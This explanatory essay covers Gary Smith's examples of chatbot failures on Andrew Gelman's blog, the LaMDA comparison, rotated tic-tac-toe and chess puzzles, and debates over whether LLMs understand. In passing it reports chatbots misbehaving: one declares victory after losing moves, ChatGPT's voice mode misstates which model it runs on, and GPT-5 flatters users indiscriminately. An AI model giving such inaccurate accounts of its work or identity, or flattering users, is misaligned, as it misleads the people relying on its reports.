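# Andrew Gelman's Blog and Gary Smith's Examples of Chatbot Failure

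## Who are Gelman and Smith, and what did the first examples show?

Andrew Gelman is a statistician at Columbia University. He writes a long-running blog on statistics and social science, much of which criticizes published research that rests on weak data. Gary Smith is an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College in California and the author of some twenty books, including one on flawed statistics, AI and big data. Since 2021 Gelman has posted Smith's examples of chatbots giving foolish answers to easy questions, and the blog's readers have argued over what the examples prove. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model (LLM) set up to hold a conversation. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text a user gives a chatbot is called a prompt.

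Smith publishes most of his examples on Mind Matters, the website of a centre where he is a senior fellow. Gelman likes Smith's writing but not everything else on the site. He has complained about one column that jeered at "Darwinists" and another that inferred consciousness from brain cells in a dish learning to play Pong.

In January 2026 Gelman listed the posts in the series in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, his phrase for AI claims that are false when made and roughly true soon afterwards. The list starts with a June 2021 post on AI in radiology. It then includes two posts on chatbots from January 2022, one each from August 2022, June 2023 and May 2024, and a January 2025 post on the word game Connections. After the list, Gelman adds new examples about chess and tic-tac-toe. The list omits at least two posts that belong in the series, one from March 2022 on GPT-3 and *AI can solve math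 olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025).

Smith has argued since before the chatbots appeared that programs that find patterns in data do not know what the data refer to. In *Chatbots: Still Dumb After All These Years* (January 2022), he wrote that they are "confined to MathWorld" and have no contact with the real world. His favourite comparison is with Nigel Richards, who has won French-language Scrabble championships without knowing what the French words mean. Smith concludes that if an LLM does not know what words mean, it cannot tell true sentences from false ones and can only produce likely ones. In Mind Matters (2023), he reported asking ChatGPT how many bears Russians had sent into space. The correct answer was none, but ChatGPT said about 49 since 1957 and, when questioned further, gave a list of names and a link to a National Geographic article that did not exist.

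Smith's last claim, made on Oxford University Press's blog (Smith, 2019), is that the danger is not so much that computers are smarter than us as that "we think computers are smarter than us". He has repeated the line almost word for word ever since, including in *Illusions* (2025) and *Computer Intelligence Versus Human Intelligence* (2026). In the latter, he ties it to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating users' own words back to them. Many users confided in it anyway. Smith worries about people delegating decisions to such systems, and in Pomona College's interview *Generative AI*, he names hiring among the decisions that people should not trust them to make.

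### How a chatbot produces an answer

An LLM writes one token, which is a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This random draw is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

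Suppose the text so far is "You should light the campfire with a", and only three words could come next. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while other temperatures sharpen or flatten them.

| Temperature | match | lighter | bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | under 1% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. At temperature 1, someone who asks once will probably read about a match, but someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of reading about the bat at least once and having an anecdote to report. A single bad answer therefore shows that the model can produce it, but is little evidence of how often it does.

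A program trained only on raw text continues documents, so it may well follow a question with another question. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on answers that people wrote or ranked. A reader named William described OpenAI's method in the comments on Gelman's *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022). Developers first train the model on examples that people prepared. The model then generates several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second program learns to imitate the rankings. Finally, the developers train the model to produce answers that the second program scores highly.

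When reading Smith's examples, it helps to know that one product name can cover several model versions, which are trained separately and differ in ability. In March 2022, "GPT-3" could mean text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002, among others. Since late 2024, many chatbots have also included a reasoning model, often labelled "thinking", which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The systems of early 2022 had no such stage.

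### Smith's questions to GPT-3

GPT-3 was OpenAI's LLM, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone could sign up to try it. Smith asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed, and published the results on 3 January 2022. The first reply was yes, because "the spiral stairs curve outwards", though it would be uncomfortable. The second was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" The third was a plain no, and the fourth was a plain yes.

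He also asked who the President of the United States was. One reply was "Lincoln". Another asked whether he wanted a random president or a particular one, and others replied with different questions, about the year of Kennedy's election or the president of Russia. None of the six replies he printed named Joe Biden. Smith knew that the program randomised its answers and thought this reasonable for small talk, but he objected that facts are not random.

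That is a fair verdict on GPT-3 as a source of advice, since two yeses, a no and a question about television would not help someone about to go down a staircase. It is weaker evidence about what the model had learned. Answers are sampled at random, so a model that favors the right answer can still give wrong ones, and four answers are too few to distinguish it from a model that is only guessing. Jackson Curtis, a reader of the blog, objected instead that GPT-3 predicts how a document will continue, so testing it with bare questions is like judging an engine as though it were a car. Smith answered that OpenAI itself offered GPT-3 for chatting.

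The third question comes closest to Smith's real subject. Smith asked GPT-3 to explain why Donald Trump's use of the word "great" on Twitter should be correlated with how warm Pyongyang gets three days later. The right answer is that the correlation is a coincidence, but GPT-3 did not give that answer in any of eight tries. One reply was that Trump's tweets draw attention to Pyongyang and bring business to the North Korean economy, which has nothing to do with temperature. Another included the price of corn, the price of krill and oil in the Sea of Okhotsk. A third cast doubt on whether any of this would raise inflation in Argentina.

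Smith cares about this sort of question because software that searches large bodies of data will always find coincidences, and somebody may act on them. In the comments on Gelman's *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help* (2022), he gave the example of Gild, whose program for rating software engineers favoured people who often visited a particular Japanese manga site. Gild's chief scientist acknowledged that the link was not causal but still defended using it. Gild's program was not a chatbot, but Smith connects the two through the idea that both handle patterns without knowing what the patterns represent. The Pyongyang answers illustrate this idea vividly, but they don't test Gild's program or anything like it.

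Gelman found the replies hilarious. He also suggested that a chatbot is there to chat, and that a person who wants a fact can use a search engine, and he closed by calling AI programs amazing and likely to improve. (Smith put the same prompts to GPT-3 again in March 2022 and got much better answers.)

### The LaMDA challenge

Smith was replying to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led an AI group at Google in Seattle. On 16 December 2021, Agüera y Arcas had posted an essay arguing that statistics do amount to understanding, illustrated with his own conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the public could not use. The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022), includes two examples about broken objects. When he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and asked what broke, LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he wrote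 that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it answered that the violin did. Grammar does not settle what "it" refers to in either sentence, so one has to know which things are fragile.

The most striking dialogue is about a woman called Alice, who puts her glasses in the drawer of a coffee table and leaves the room. Bob sneaks in and hides them under a sofa cushion. The question is where Alice will look first when she comes back. The answer is the drawer, since she does not know what Bob did, and getting it right requires separating what Alice believes from what is true. LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer and added that Bob had moved the glasses. Tomek, a reader of Gelman's blog, gave GPT-3 the same story in January 2022, using OpenAI's standard chat introduction. GPT-3 first replied that the glasses were under a cushion, which answers a different question. When Tomek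 asked again where Alice would look, it named the cushion Bob was sitting on. When he asked why not the drawer, it replied, "I don't know. Why not?"

This was the closest anyone came to a direct comparison, and it favours LaMDA. But it compares one reader's run with one dialogue that Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, had chosen to print. He wrote that his examples were not atypical but warned that LaMDA's replies were sometimes off-target or nonsensical, and he gave no count of these failures.

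The two systems were also built differently. Google had fine-tuned LaMDA for conversation on a few thousand turns of dialogue, which human raters marked for how sensible and specific they were. On a question about its favourite island, "I don't know" got negative feedback and "Hawaii" got positive feedback, even though LaMDA has never been to an island. Agüera y Arcas readily called the result bullshit, since the training had rewarded it. LaMDA also generated about twenty candidate replies at each turn and showed the user only the one an automatic ranking put first, whereas Smith read the first reply GPT-3 generated.

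Gelman had a simpler complaint, which was that Agüera y Arcas and Smith had reached opposite conclusions by asking different systems different questions. Nobody could tell from what they had published why their results differed. Agüera y Arcas may have picked questions that LaMDA could handle, or tuned the program. Smith may have looked for questions that would make a chatbot look silly. Or LaMDA may just have been much better.

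So he proposed that Smith give Agüera y Arcas's prompts to GPT-3 and Agüera y Arcas give Smith's to LaMDA, and that each also rerun his own prompts with the settings he had used before. Gelman counted twelve prompts. Eight came from the Google essay, including "Is a carnation red?" and "are you a philosophical zombie?" (a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience). Smith's four were about the stairs, the president, Pyongyang, and whether Treasury rates or the temperature in Curtin, Australia, would better predict stock prices. Each prompt would run three times in separate conversations, with default settings and no special tuning, giving 36 answers from each system.

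The request was sensible and much better than what either man had done, but nobody in the thread seems to have noticed that Gelman's list gives only the opening message of each Google dialogue. The prompt about Alice stops at "Are you with me so far?", before Bob is mentioned, and the bowling-ball prompts stop before the question about what broke. A system could pass by answering "yes" and "that's too bad". Three runs are also few. If a system gave a foolish answer one time in five, three runs would miss it about half the time.

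For his half, Smith opened OpenAI's ready-made chat example, left every setting unchanged and entered the Google prompts. Gelman found the replies amusingly unimpressive. For the other half, Gelman tried to reach Agüera y Arcas through a colleague at Google and then emailed him directly, but got no reply. Later in 2022, he asked on the blog for help from any reader who worked at Google and had access to LaMDA.

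One such reader, James, who identified himself as a Google employee, explained that the company had a general language model with 137 billion parameters and that LaMDA was a version of it with further training on dialogue. He asked which one Gelman meant, but said he could not run either. In March Smith wrote in *The AI Illusion* (2022) that nobody at Google had answered, "presumably because they are not permitted to". By then Gelman had begun to suspect that the published dialogues involved special training and heavy editing, though he did not think Agüera y Arcas was lying. His only evidence was the silence and the quality of the conversations, and employees of a company that had not released its product could be expected to stay silent.

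In June another reader pasted in part of a conversation between LaMDA and Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had declared it sentient. This was another dialogue chosen by an insider. No one ever posted the 36 answers in the thread. In the last long comment, a reader went through Gelman's prompts but had run them on ChatGPT.

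## What happened when the prompts were run again?

### The March 2022 accusation

Smith was the first to rerun his January questions. On 18 March 2022 he asked GPT-3 twice about walking downstairs backwards, and it advised against doing so both times. When asked about Trump's tweets and the temperature in Pyongyang, it now replied every time that there was "no known reason for this correlation". Smith also tried two unfinished stories that Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two critics of LLMs, had once given to GPT-3. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 had earlier suggested sawing the door in half, and now it suggested eating in the dining room.

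Smith had just read OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, the fine-tuned form of GPT-3. It mentioned about 40 contractors who labelled data, and he suspected that they were correcting the answers he had published. So on 18 March he made up and asked new questions, then asked them again the next day.

| Prompt | GPT-3, 18 March 2022 | GPT-3, 19 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Should I start a campfire with a match or a bat? | It depends on the situation | A match |
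| Should a quarterback lie down before he throws? | There is no easy answer | No |
| Should I use random numbers to grade my students? | There is no definitive answer | No, grades should reflect performance |
| Is it easier to catch a box or an angry cat? | The box, because boxes are larger | The box, because it does not move |

Smith concluded in Mind Matters that people were probably hand-coding the good answers. He compared GPT-3 to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a chess master hidden inside. On 19 March, a slightly different question, whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, still got an evasive reply, and Smith thought this confirmed his theory. Gelman repeated the accusation on his blog, under a headline about OpenAI "hiring an army of humans to fix GPT's bad answers".

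OpenAI did use contractors, but according to its paper on InstructGPT, their job was to supply sample answers and rankings for fine-tuning, which works without anyone reading a user's question and writing a reply. Jack, a commenter who had worked at OpenAI and co-written the GPT-3 paper, called Gelman's post wildly inaccurate. Other readers thought Smith had been misled by the randomness of sampling. One ran the campfire question several times and got answers ranging from "A match" to the claim that either a match or a bat would do.

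But sampling is a poor explanation of what Smith reported. He replied that he had asked repeatedly and got one answer throughout 18 March and a different one throughout 19 March. He did not say how many times he asked. If he asked five times a day, and the model gave the first answer with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the chance of getting the first answer five times and then the second five times would be p⁵(1 − p)⁵. This is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, when p is one half. Smith also saw the answers to several questions switch at once, so the switch was probably not due to luck.

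One reader found a likely explanation for the changed answers, which is that Smith had used two versions of GPT-3. When this reader ran Smith's prompts on both, the 18 March answers matched text-davinci-001, which hedged more, and the 19 March answers matched the newer text-davinci-002. Anyone could check this by running the prompts with the temperature set to zero. A change of version would explain why the answers switched so cleanly without any editors. It would also explain why the question about the box and the match still got an evasive answer, since a better model can still be bad at particular questions. It is less clear why the version changed. OpenAI may have changed the default overnight, or Smith may have selected a different model without noticing. Another user noticed at around that time that 002 had become the default, which favours a change by OpenAI.

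Smith's next rerun also counts against the idea that hidden editors were changing GPT-3's answers. On 28 March he asked again about grading students with random numbers, and GPT-3's response was that no one answer fits all situations and that he should use his best judgement. An editor would have had no reason to replace a good answer with that one.

Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, asked OpenAI about the accusation, and a spokesperson told her the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote on Gelman's blog, "I was mistaken." He was still understandably puzzled that the answer could change overnight from consistently evasive to consistently sensible. Gelman added a postscript calling his post misleading and replaced the headline with a neutral one about mixing humans and algorithms. He thought an unannounced update, or just the program's many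 settings, might explain the change. Mind Matters kept Smith's article online without a correction.

In the same thread, Smith also overestimated GPT-3's arithmetic. He wrote that asking it to cube 111222333 would reveal it as a computer, since it would answer correctly and faster than a person could. The pseudonymous writer Gwern tried this and got a 12-digit number, but the correct answer has 25 digits. GPT-3 had no calculator, and it broke long numbers into odd tokens that made arithmetic harder. Gelman then tried smaller numbers. GPT-3 cubed 112 correctly but gave 1331, the cube of 11, as the cube of 111.

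### Two games that do not change

Readers most often reran the prompt about "90-degree tic-tac-toe", which Smith presents as a new game. It uses the ordinary grid, turned 90 degrees to the right before play starts. If the cells are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, the turn moves corners to corners (1 to 3, 3 to 9, 9 to 7 and 7 to 1) and edges to edges (2 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 to 2), while the centre stays put. The eight winning lines therefore move as follows.

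| Winning line | Where the turn puts it |
|---|---|
| 1-2-3, top row | 3-6-9, right column |
| 4-5-6, middle row | 2-5-8, middle column |
| 7-8-9, bottom row | 1-4-7, left column |
| 1-4-7, left column | 3-2-1, top row |
| 2-5-8, middle column | 6-5-4, middle row |
| 3-6-9, right column | 9-8-7, bottom row |
| 1-5-9, diagonal | 3-5-7, the other diagonal |
| 3-5-7, diagonal | 9-5-1, the other diagonal |

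Turning the board moves every winning line onto a winning line, and no two land in the same place. Any game on the original board therefore has a move-for-move copy on the turned one. An empty grid also looks the same after the turn, so the players would not see anything unusual. A fully correct answer needs both points, because a game can be strategically identical to another and still look strange.

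Smith gave the prompt to four chatbots, and Gelman posted the results in February 2025 in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, wrote that the gameplay "might remain the same" but that the rotated view could be a novel experience. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, wrote that the turned grid might disorient players and make winning moves harder to spot. Microsoft's Copilot praised the fresh perspective, and Google's Gemini Flash wrote that the rotation would significantly change the strategy. Smith then asked which direction would be harder for expert players. o1, DeepSeek and Copilot all answered left, and DeepSeek explained that experts would have to break their muscle memory.

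The chess version, from Abhijit Mahabal and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, has a better design. Mahabal told o1 that knights and bishops would swap both their starting squares and their moves. White normally has a knight on the square b1 and a bishop on c1. After both swaps, b1 holds a bishop that moves like a knight, and c1 holds a knight that moves like a bishop. Every square therefore holds a piece with the moves it would have in ordinary chess, and only the names and shapes are different. Hofstadter then suggested resculpting the pieces so that the knight looks like a bishop and the bishop like a knight. The piece on b1 then looks and moves like a knight, and the board is back to normal.

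The two steps separate strategy from appearance. After Mahabal's changes, a human player might slip up, because a piece shaped like a bishop would jump like a knight. A chatbot could reasonably warn about this, as long as it also said that the underlying game was the same. After Hofstadter's change there is nothing to warn about, but o1 missed this as well. It reasoned for 28 seconds and wrote 1,406 words, ending with a recommendation that players build new "muscle memory" for the unfamiliar pieces.

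Smith returned to tic-tac-toe when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and published the conversation in Mind Matters as *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe* (2025). This time the model correctly explained that every winning line maps onto another winning line, so perfect players would notice no difference, but it then said that the rotation makes the game harder for humans. Asked to rank the rotations, it called a right turn the most confusing, a left turn less so and a half turn the least, although all three leave the same empty grid. Smith gave GPT-5 three prompts and thought this one was the most revealing, though he later reported in Mind Matters that his readers laughed more at a mislabelled possum.

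Gelman saw no improvement on the earlier attempt, which seems too harsh. In February, o1 had written only that the gameplay might stay the same, and Gemini Flash had written that the strategy would change a lot. GPT-5 gave the correct argument for why the game does not change, but then failed to apply it to human players.

### What readers found

Readers of the blog tried the same puzzles on whatever models they had. In the table, the February 2025 results come from comments on Smith's four-chatbot test, and the January 2026 results come from comments on *Retroactively Validated Hype*. The table also includes Smith's GPT-5 conversation for comparison.

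| Date | Model | Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | o3-mini, first reader | Tic-tac-toe | Treated the games as different; after step-by-step questions, called them "essentially identical" but still claimed a difference in perception |
| February 2025 | o3-mini, second reader | Tic-tac-toe | Said at once that the strategy was unchanged; added that the turn might confuse newcomers |
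| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tic-tac-toe | Said the game was identical and no harder for experts; called the direction an aesthetic choice |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, probably the default mode (Smith's test) | Tic-tac-toe | Proved the symmetry, then said humans would find the game harder |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, thinking mode | Tic-tac-toe | Said the empty board looks exactly the same; showed some confusion in other conversations |
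| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Tic-tac-toe, reworded | Said it was exactly the same game |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tic-tac-toe, reworded | Made fun of the invention; the corner opening was "still the corner opening" |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2, thinking mode | Chess | Spotted the trick immediately |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3, fast mode | Chess | Failed |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3, thinking mode | Chess | Recognised the mistake when the reader had it repeat the exercise |
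| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tic-tac-toe | Said that one turn before play leaves the game and the board's appearance unchanged |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, version not given | Chess, reworded | Missed the point; called the variant exciting and said that known openings would vanish |

Gelman judged these answers strictly. The second reader's o3-mini answer included the claim that the turn might confuse newcomers or give the game a fresh look, which Gelman called completely incorrect. A reader named Dan said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got the puzzle completely right, but Gelman disagreed. He wrote that the choice of direction was not "purely aesthetic", because there is no aesthetic change, and that the game was not "functionally identical to regular tic-tac-toe", because it is regular tic-tac-toe.

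The first objection is right, and it applies to many of the better answers. The second is hard to accept, since a thing is functionally identical to itself. The results depend a good deal on the marking scheme. If passing only requires stating that the strategy is unchanged, the second reader's o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in February 2025, within days of Gelman's post. If it also requires stating that nothing looks different, both failed, and the first clear passes in the table are from August.

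In January 2026, Gelman introduced the chess and tic-tac-toe conversations with the words "Most recently", but he had already posted the tic-tac-toe answers, which came from o1, in February 2025. A reader pointed out that o1 was ancient by the standards of the field and that GPT-5.2 had no trouble with the chess puzzle. The models used in the reruns are no longer the newest either. On an index of model capabilities published by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores more than 162.

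A model that explains the symmetry correctly may still be unable to play the game. In August 2025 one reader asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play ordinary tic-tac-toe and to state its strategy before each move. It made losing moves and then declared victory. It could describe the error when the reader asked about it, but then made the same error again.

### How far to trust the reruns

The table is probably roughly right in showing steady progress, with some of the weaker modes lagging behind, but the evidence is looser than the layout suggests. The readers chose what to try and what to post, and they may have favored surprising answers. Most of them reported a single conversation per model, so sampling alone could explain why two readers got different results from o3-mini. Their set-ups also differed in ways that could have mattered, since the first reader had already played a game with the model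 and the second had standing instructions that affected the style of its answers.

The wording of the prompts also matters. The reader who tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro told them that the new game was "just like the ordinary 3×3 tic-tac-toe", apart from the rotation, which revealed much of the answer. Smith never gave such a strong hint, and in his later questions he assumed that the rotation made a difference. The Gemini 3 comparison has a similar flaw. The thinking mode did better than the fast mode, but only after the reader had asked for a second attempt, which hinted that something was wrong with the first.

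It is often unclear which model produced an answer. In August 2025, a reader thought Smith had used the weaker version of GPT-5 that free users got by default, but Smith's article gives only the name "GPT 5.0". The business professor Ethan Mollick complained that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model might even switch in the middle of a conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

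Asking the chatbot which model it is running on is no help. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, described a viral video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's (it has four). The chatbot claimed to be running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6, though the mistake is just as annoying for the user.

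Contamination makes the later successes especially hard to interpret, because a model that gave the right answer may have worked it out or drawn it from published text. A reader pointed out in January 2026 that everyone in the discussion had found the puzzle on the internet, where a chatbot could also find it, in training or through a web search. By then the tic-tac-toe prompt had been circulating for a year, and Futurism, a technology news site, had reprinted its key line and explained that the rotation changes nothing.

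Contamination cannot explain every result in the table, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Smith published the prompt, so the good answers of February 2025 did not come from training on it. And Gemini 3's fast mode and DeepSeek still failed the chess puzzle after a year of publicity. The easiest way to avoid contamination is to invent a new game that leaves everything unchanged and run it many times, but nobody in these threads reported doing this.

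Other people did count for another of Smith's examples, which used Connections, a daily New York Times puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. Smith tried the puzzle of 6 January 2025 on several chatbots and described the results in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Flunk Word Game Connections* (2025). One group was BOOT, RUM, ARS and BUT, words for the backside with the last letter missing. o1 failed twice, with different groupings each time, and once listed PICNIC as a type of movement. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude and Copilot also failed. Copilot used three words twice and left out three others.

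Samdarshi, Mustafa and colleagues had collected 438 of these puzzles for *Connecting the Dots* and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best LLM they tested, completely solved only 18% of them. Novice and expert human players both did better. o1 was much stronger on a benchmark maintained by the GitHub user lechmazur, which uses an extended version of the game. The benchmark has a separate score for the newest 100 puzzles to reduce the risk that a model has seen the solutions. In spring 2025 results, o1 scored 70.2% on those puzzles, o1-pro 81.5% and DeepSeek R1 37.8%. Smith's single puzzle therefore gave a fair impression of Claude, if he was using 3.5 Sonnet, but a misleading one of o1.

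## Do the failures show a lack of understanding?

Smith thinks all these errors happen because LLMs do not know what words mean. In *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (Mind Matters, January 2026), he described LLMs as data-mining programs that look for patterns in words instead of numbers. An ordinary data-mining program would find the same correlations if its columns were labeled with random characters, because it has no information about what the columns measure. Smith thinks LLMs process words the same way, and that making them larger will not help.

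Smith's best recent example is a joke by the comedian Will Rogers, that when the Okies left Oklahoma for California they raised the average intelligence in both states. This is possible if the migrants were below Oklahoma's average but above California's. Suppose three Oklahomans score 100, 110 and 120, and two Californians score 80 and 90. If the Oklahoman who scored 100 moves, Oklahoma's average rises from 110 to 115 and California's from 85 to 90. In November 2025, Smith reported in Mind Matters that he had asked GPT-5 six times to explain the joke, each time in a new chat, and that five of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer was that the migrants were less intelligent than the Californians and still raised California's average, which is impossible.

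This is better evidence than most of his earlier examples because he repeated the question and because GPT-5's training data probably included a correct explanation of the joke, which has its own Wikipedia article. But GPT-5 got one answer in six right. If it has no grasp of averages, that answer needs another explanation, such as memorized text. If it has some grasp, the five wrong answers still have to be explained.

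When correspondents objected that nobody needs an LLM to rotate a tic-tac-toe grid, Smith replied that he meant his examples to show that LLMs are inherently unreliable. This claim is more modest than the claim that they understand nothing, and his evidence supports it much better. In October 2025, he described in Mind Matters a machine that pays $1 a year for ten years, and asked what it is worth to someone who requires an 11% return. The financial site Motley Fool had said $3.52, which is the value of a single $10 payment at the end. The right figure is about $5.89, because most of the money comes sooner. Smith twice asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Copilot and DeepSeek whether the machine was worth $3.52, more, or less, and did the same with a question about averages. He later wrote that a model might contradict itself within seconds. Contradictions like these are a good reason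 not to take financial advice from a chatbot, but they could have several causes.

### Is there a difference that anyone could detect?

Agüera y Arcas qualified the claim that Smith disputes. He wrote that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", meaning any sense that an observation could prove wrong. He thinks that concepts are patterns of correlation, association and generalization, which a neural network can learn from text as well as from eyes or fingertips. He cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. He would retire the phrase "fake understanding" because, when a model answers correctly, no observation could settle whether its understanding is fake. But Keller had felt cheeks and breezes, while LaMDA had learned only from text, so the example is weaker than it looks.

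Gelman joked that, judging by Smith's examples, Agüera y Arcas's claim was not only falsifiable but had been falsified. That is a fair judgment of GPT-3, but Agüera y Arcas was proposing to judge systems by what they do, and a system can fail that standard without showing that the standard is wrong. One reader made the more serious objection that a program of fewer than 300 lines of if-then rules can play perfect tic-tac-toe, matching an expert's moves exactly, but obviously understands nothing. The reader thought this difference in understanding was real, but agreed that it was not falsifiable.

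This is true as long as the test uses the ordinary board. On a 4×4 board the program has no rule to apply, whereas a person who knows what a line is could start playing immediately. So at least part of what people mean by understanding shows up in behavior when the task changes. One of Smith's own comparisons also suggests this. The writer James Somers had asked in the New Yorker how convincing an illusion of understanding must be before we stop calling it an illusion. Smith answered that an illusion is an illusion however good it is, and asked whether we should trust the magicians Penn and Teller to catch bullets in their teeth from different guns. Changing a chatbot's task is a similar test, and one we can run safely.

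### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between the forms of language, such as marks on a page, and what speakers use those forms to communicate.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because earlier conversations cover it. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can send back some praise, but it cannot build the catapult because it has no idea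 what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. When a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, the octopus cannot give any useful advice.

Koller commented on Gelman's blog in January 2022 that Smith's examples illustrated the argument "beautifully", and that he and Bender had found similar ones with GPT-2. Gelman doubted that the octopus would ever work out the catapult, but thought it could still be useful if it admitted the question was beyond it. Another reader was less sure that the octopus understood nothing. It might notice that "catapult" often appears in accounts of battles, infer that a catapult is some sort of weapon, and use the word correctly. Its understanding would be incomplete, like most people's.

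The thought experiment supports two conclusions. The first is a prediction that the octopus will fail when A needs help with something new. Later models have weakened this prediction, since text turns out to contain a great deal of information about the world. When a reader reran Smith's question about the stairs on an early ChatGPT (its knowledge ended in September 2021), it answered that walking backwards makes it harder to judge the distance between steps. The second conclusion is that even an octopus that gave excellent advice about bears would not have connected the word "bear" to any bear. This follows from the definition of meaning, so neither Smith's examples of failure nor chatbots' successes are evidence for or against it.

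Bender has also used a version with a library full of Thai books. A commenter quoted in *Trip to library* (2025) said that a person shut in there could not say what a sentence meant and that an LLM would have a good chance of doing so, but still did not think the LLM would understand anything. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues instead that LLMs do have a way of mapping words onto meaning. An LLM represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with related uses get related lists. Whether that counts as understanding depends on the definition. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not, and the researcher Keyon Vafa says that his field has no consensus on what understanding would mean.

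Bob Carpenter, a computer scientist who often works with Gelman, thinks the way people use words settles such questions. In *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), he compares "intelligent" with "water", a word everyone uses even though nobody can say how many minerals turn water into mud. People who just want to know whether to rely on a chatbot can probably leave the definition open. Even *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* accepts that readers can get true beliefs and knowledge from those outputs.

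### Other explanations for the errors

Some readers thought the tic-tac-toe answers were due more to politeness than to a lack of understanding. One commenter on *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* wrote that developers train an assistant to be helpful and not to offend, so it plays along with a trick question. The commenter added that it answers correctly when asked directly whether the rotated game is equivalent. Gelman replied that the chatbot is programmed to play along, and that this was the point of the example, because many people credit chatbots with an understanding they don't have.

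That reply is a good warning to users, but it concedes much of the argument about understanding, since a model that answers the direct question correctly has at least some of the ability. Another reader described a computer scientist who asked an older model whether the stock market would be up or down the following Sunday. The model answered that this was unknowable, but he had wanted it to point out that the market is closed on Sundays. The reader said that a model will mention this if someone asks whether the question is answerable. Smith noticed the same eagerness to please in GPT-5, and argued in Mind Matters that it praises users indiscriminately because it does not know what words mean. But training on human ratings would also produce flattery, and a model that flatters users may still be able to tell that the praise is undeserved.

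A different complaint was that Smith's tests were "contrived to generate a negative outcome" and therefore worthless. Another reader answered that this was a virtue, because anyone testing something wants to find where it fails. Smith's approach is right for finding faults, but it gives no estimate of how common they are, and he needs one to show that LLMs are unreliable in general.

Others blamed weak spatial reasoning. One reader pointed out that people, even blind people, can rotate an object in their heads without putting it into words. GPT-5's August 2025 answer fits this explanation well, because it got the mathematics of the symmetry right but was wrong about what players would see. The explanation does not fit the Will Rogers joke, which depends on averages rather than spatial reasoning.

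*The Carwash Test, Part II* (chorrocks, 2026), an independent newsletter, tested various models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Of 51 scored runs, 21 failed and only 11 passed cleanly. With thinking switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Smith's theory predicts this kind of mistake, and it is harder to dismiss than the rotated tic-tac-toe example.

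Another question is how people would do. One reader observed that plenty of people argue confidently about climate science or tariffs without knowing much about them, and almost never admit it. Dale, a regular commenter, wrote in January 2026 that examples of AI mistakes were of little use to him without a comparison with human ones. Gelman had already told him that Smith was really criticizing people who attribute agency or reliability to AI because of the hype, which is true but doesn't show how AI mistakes compare with human ones.

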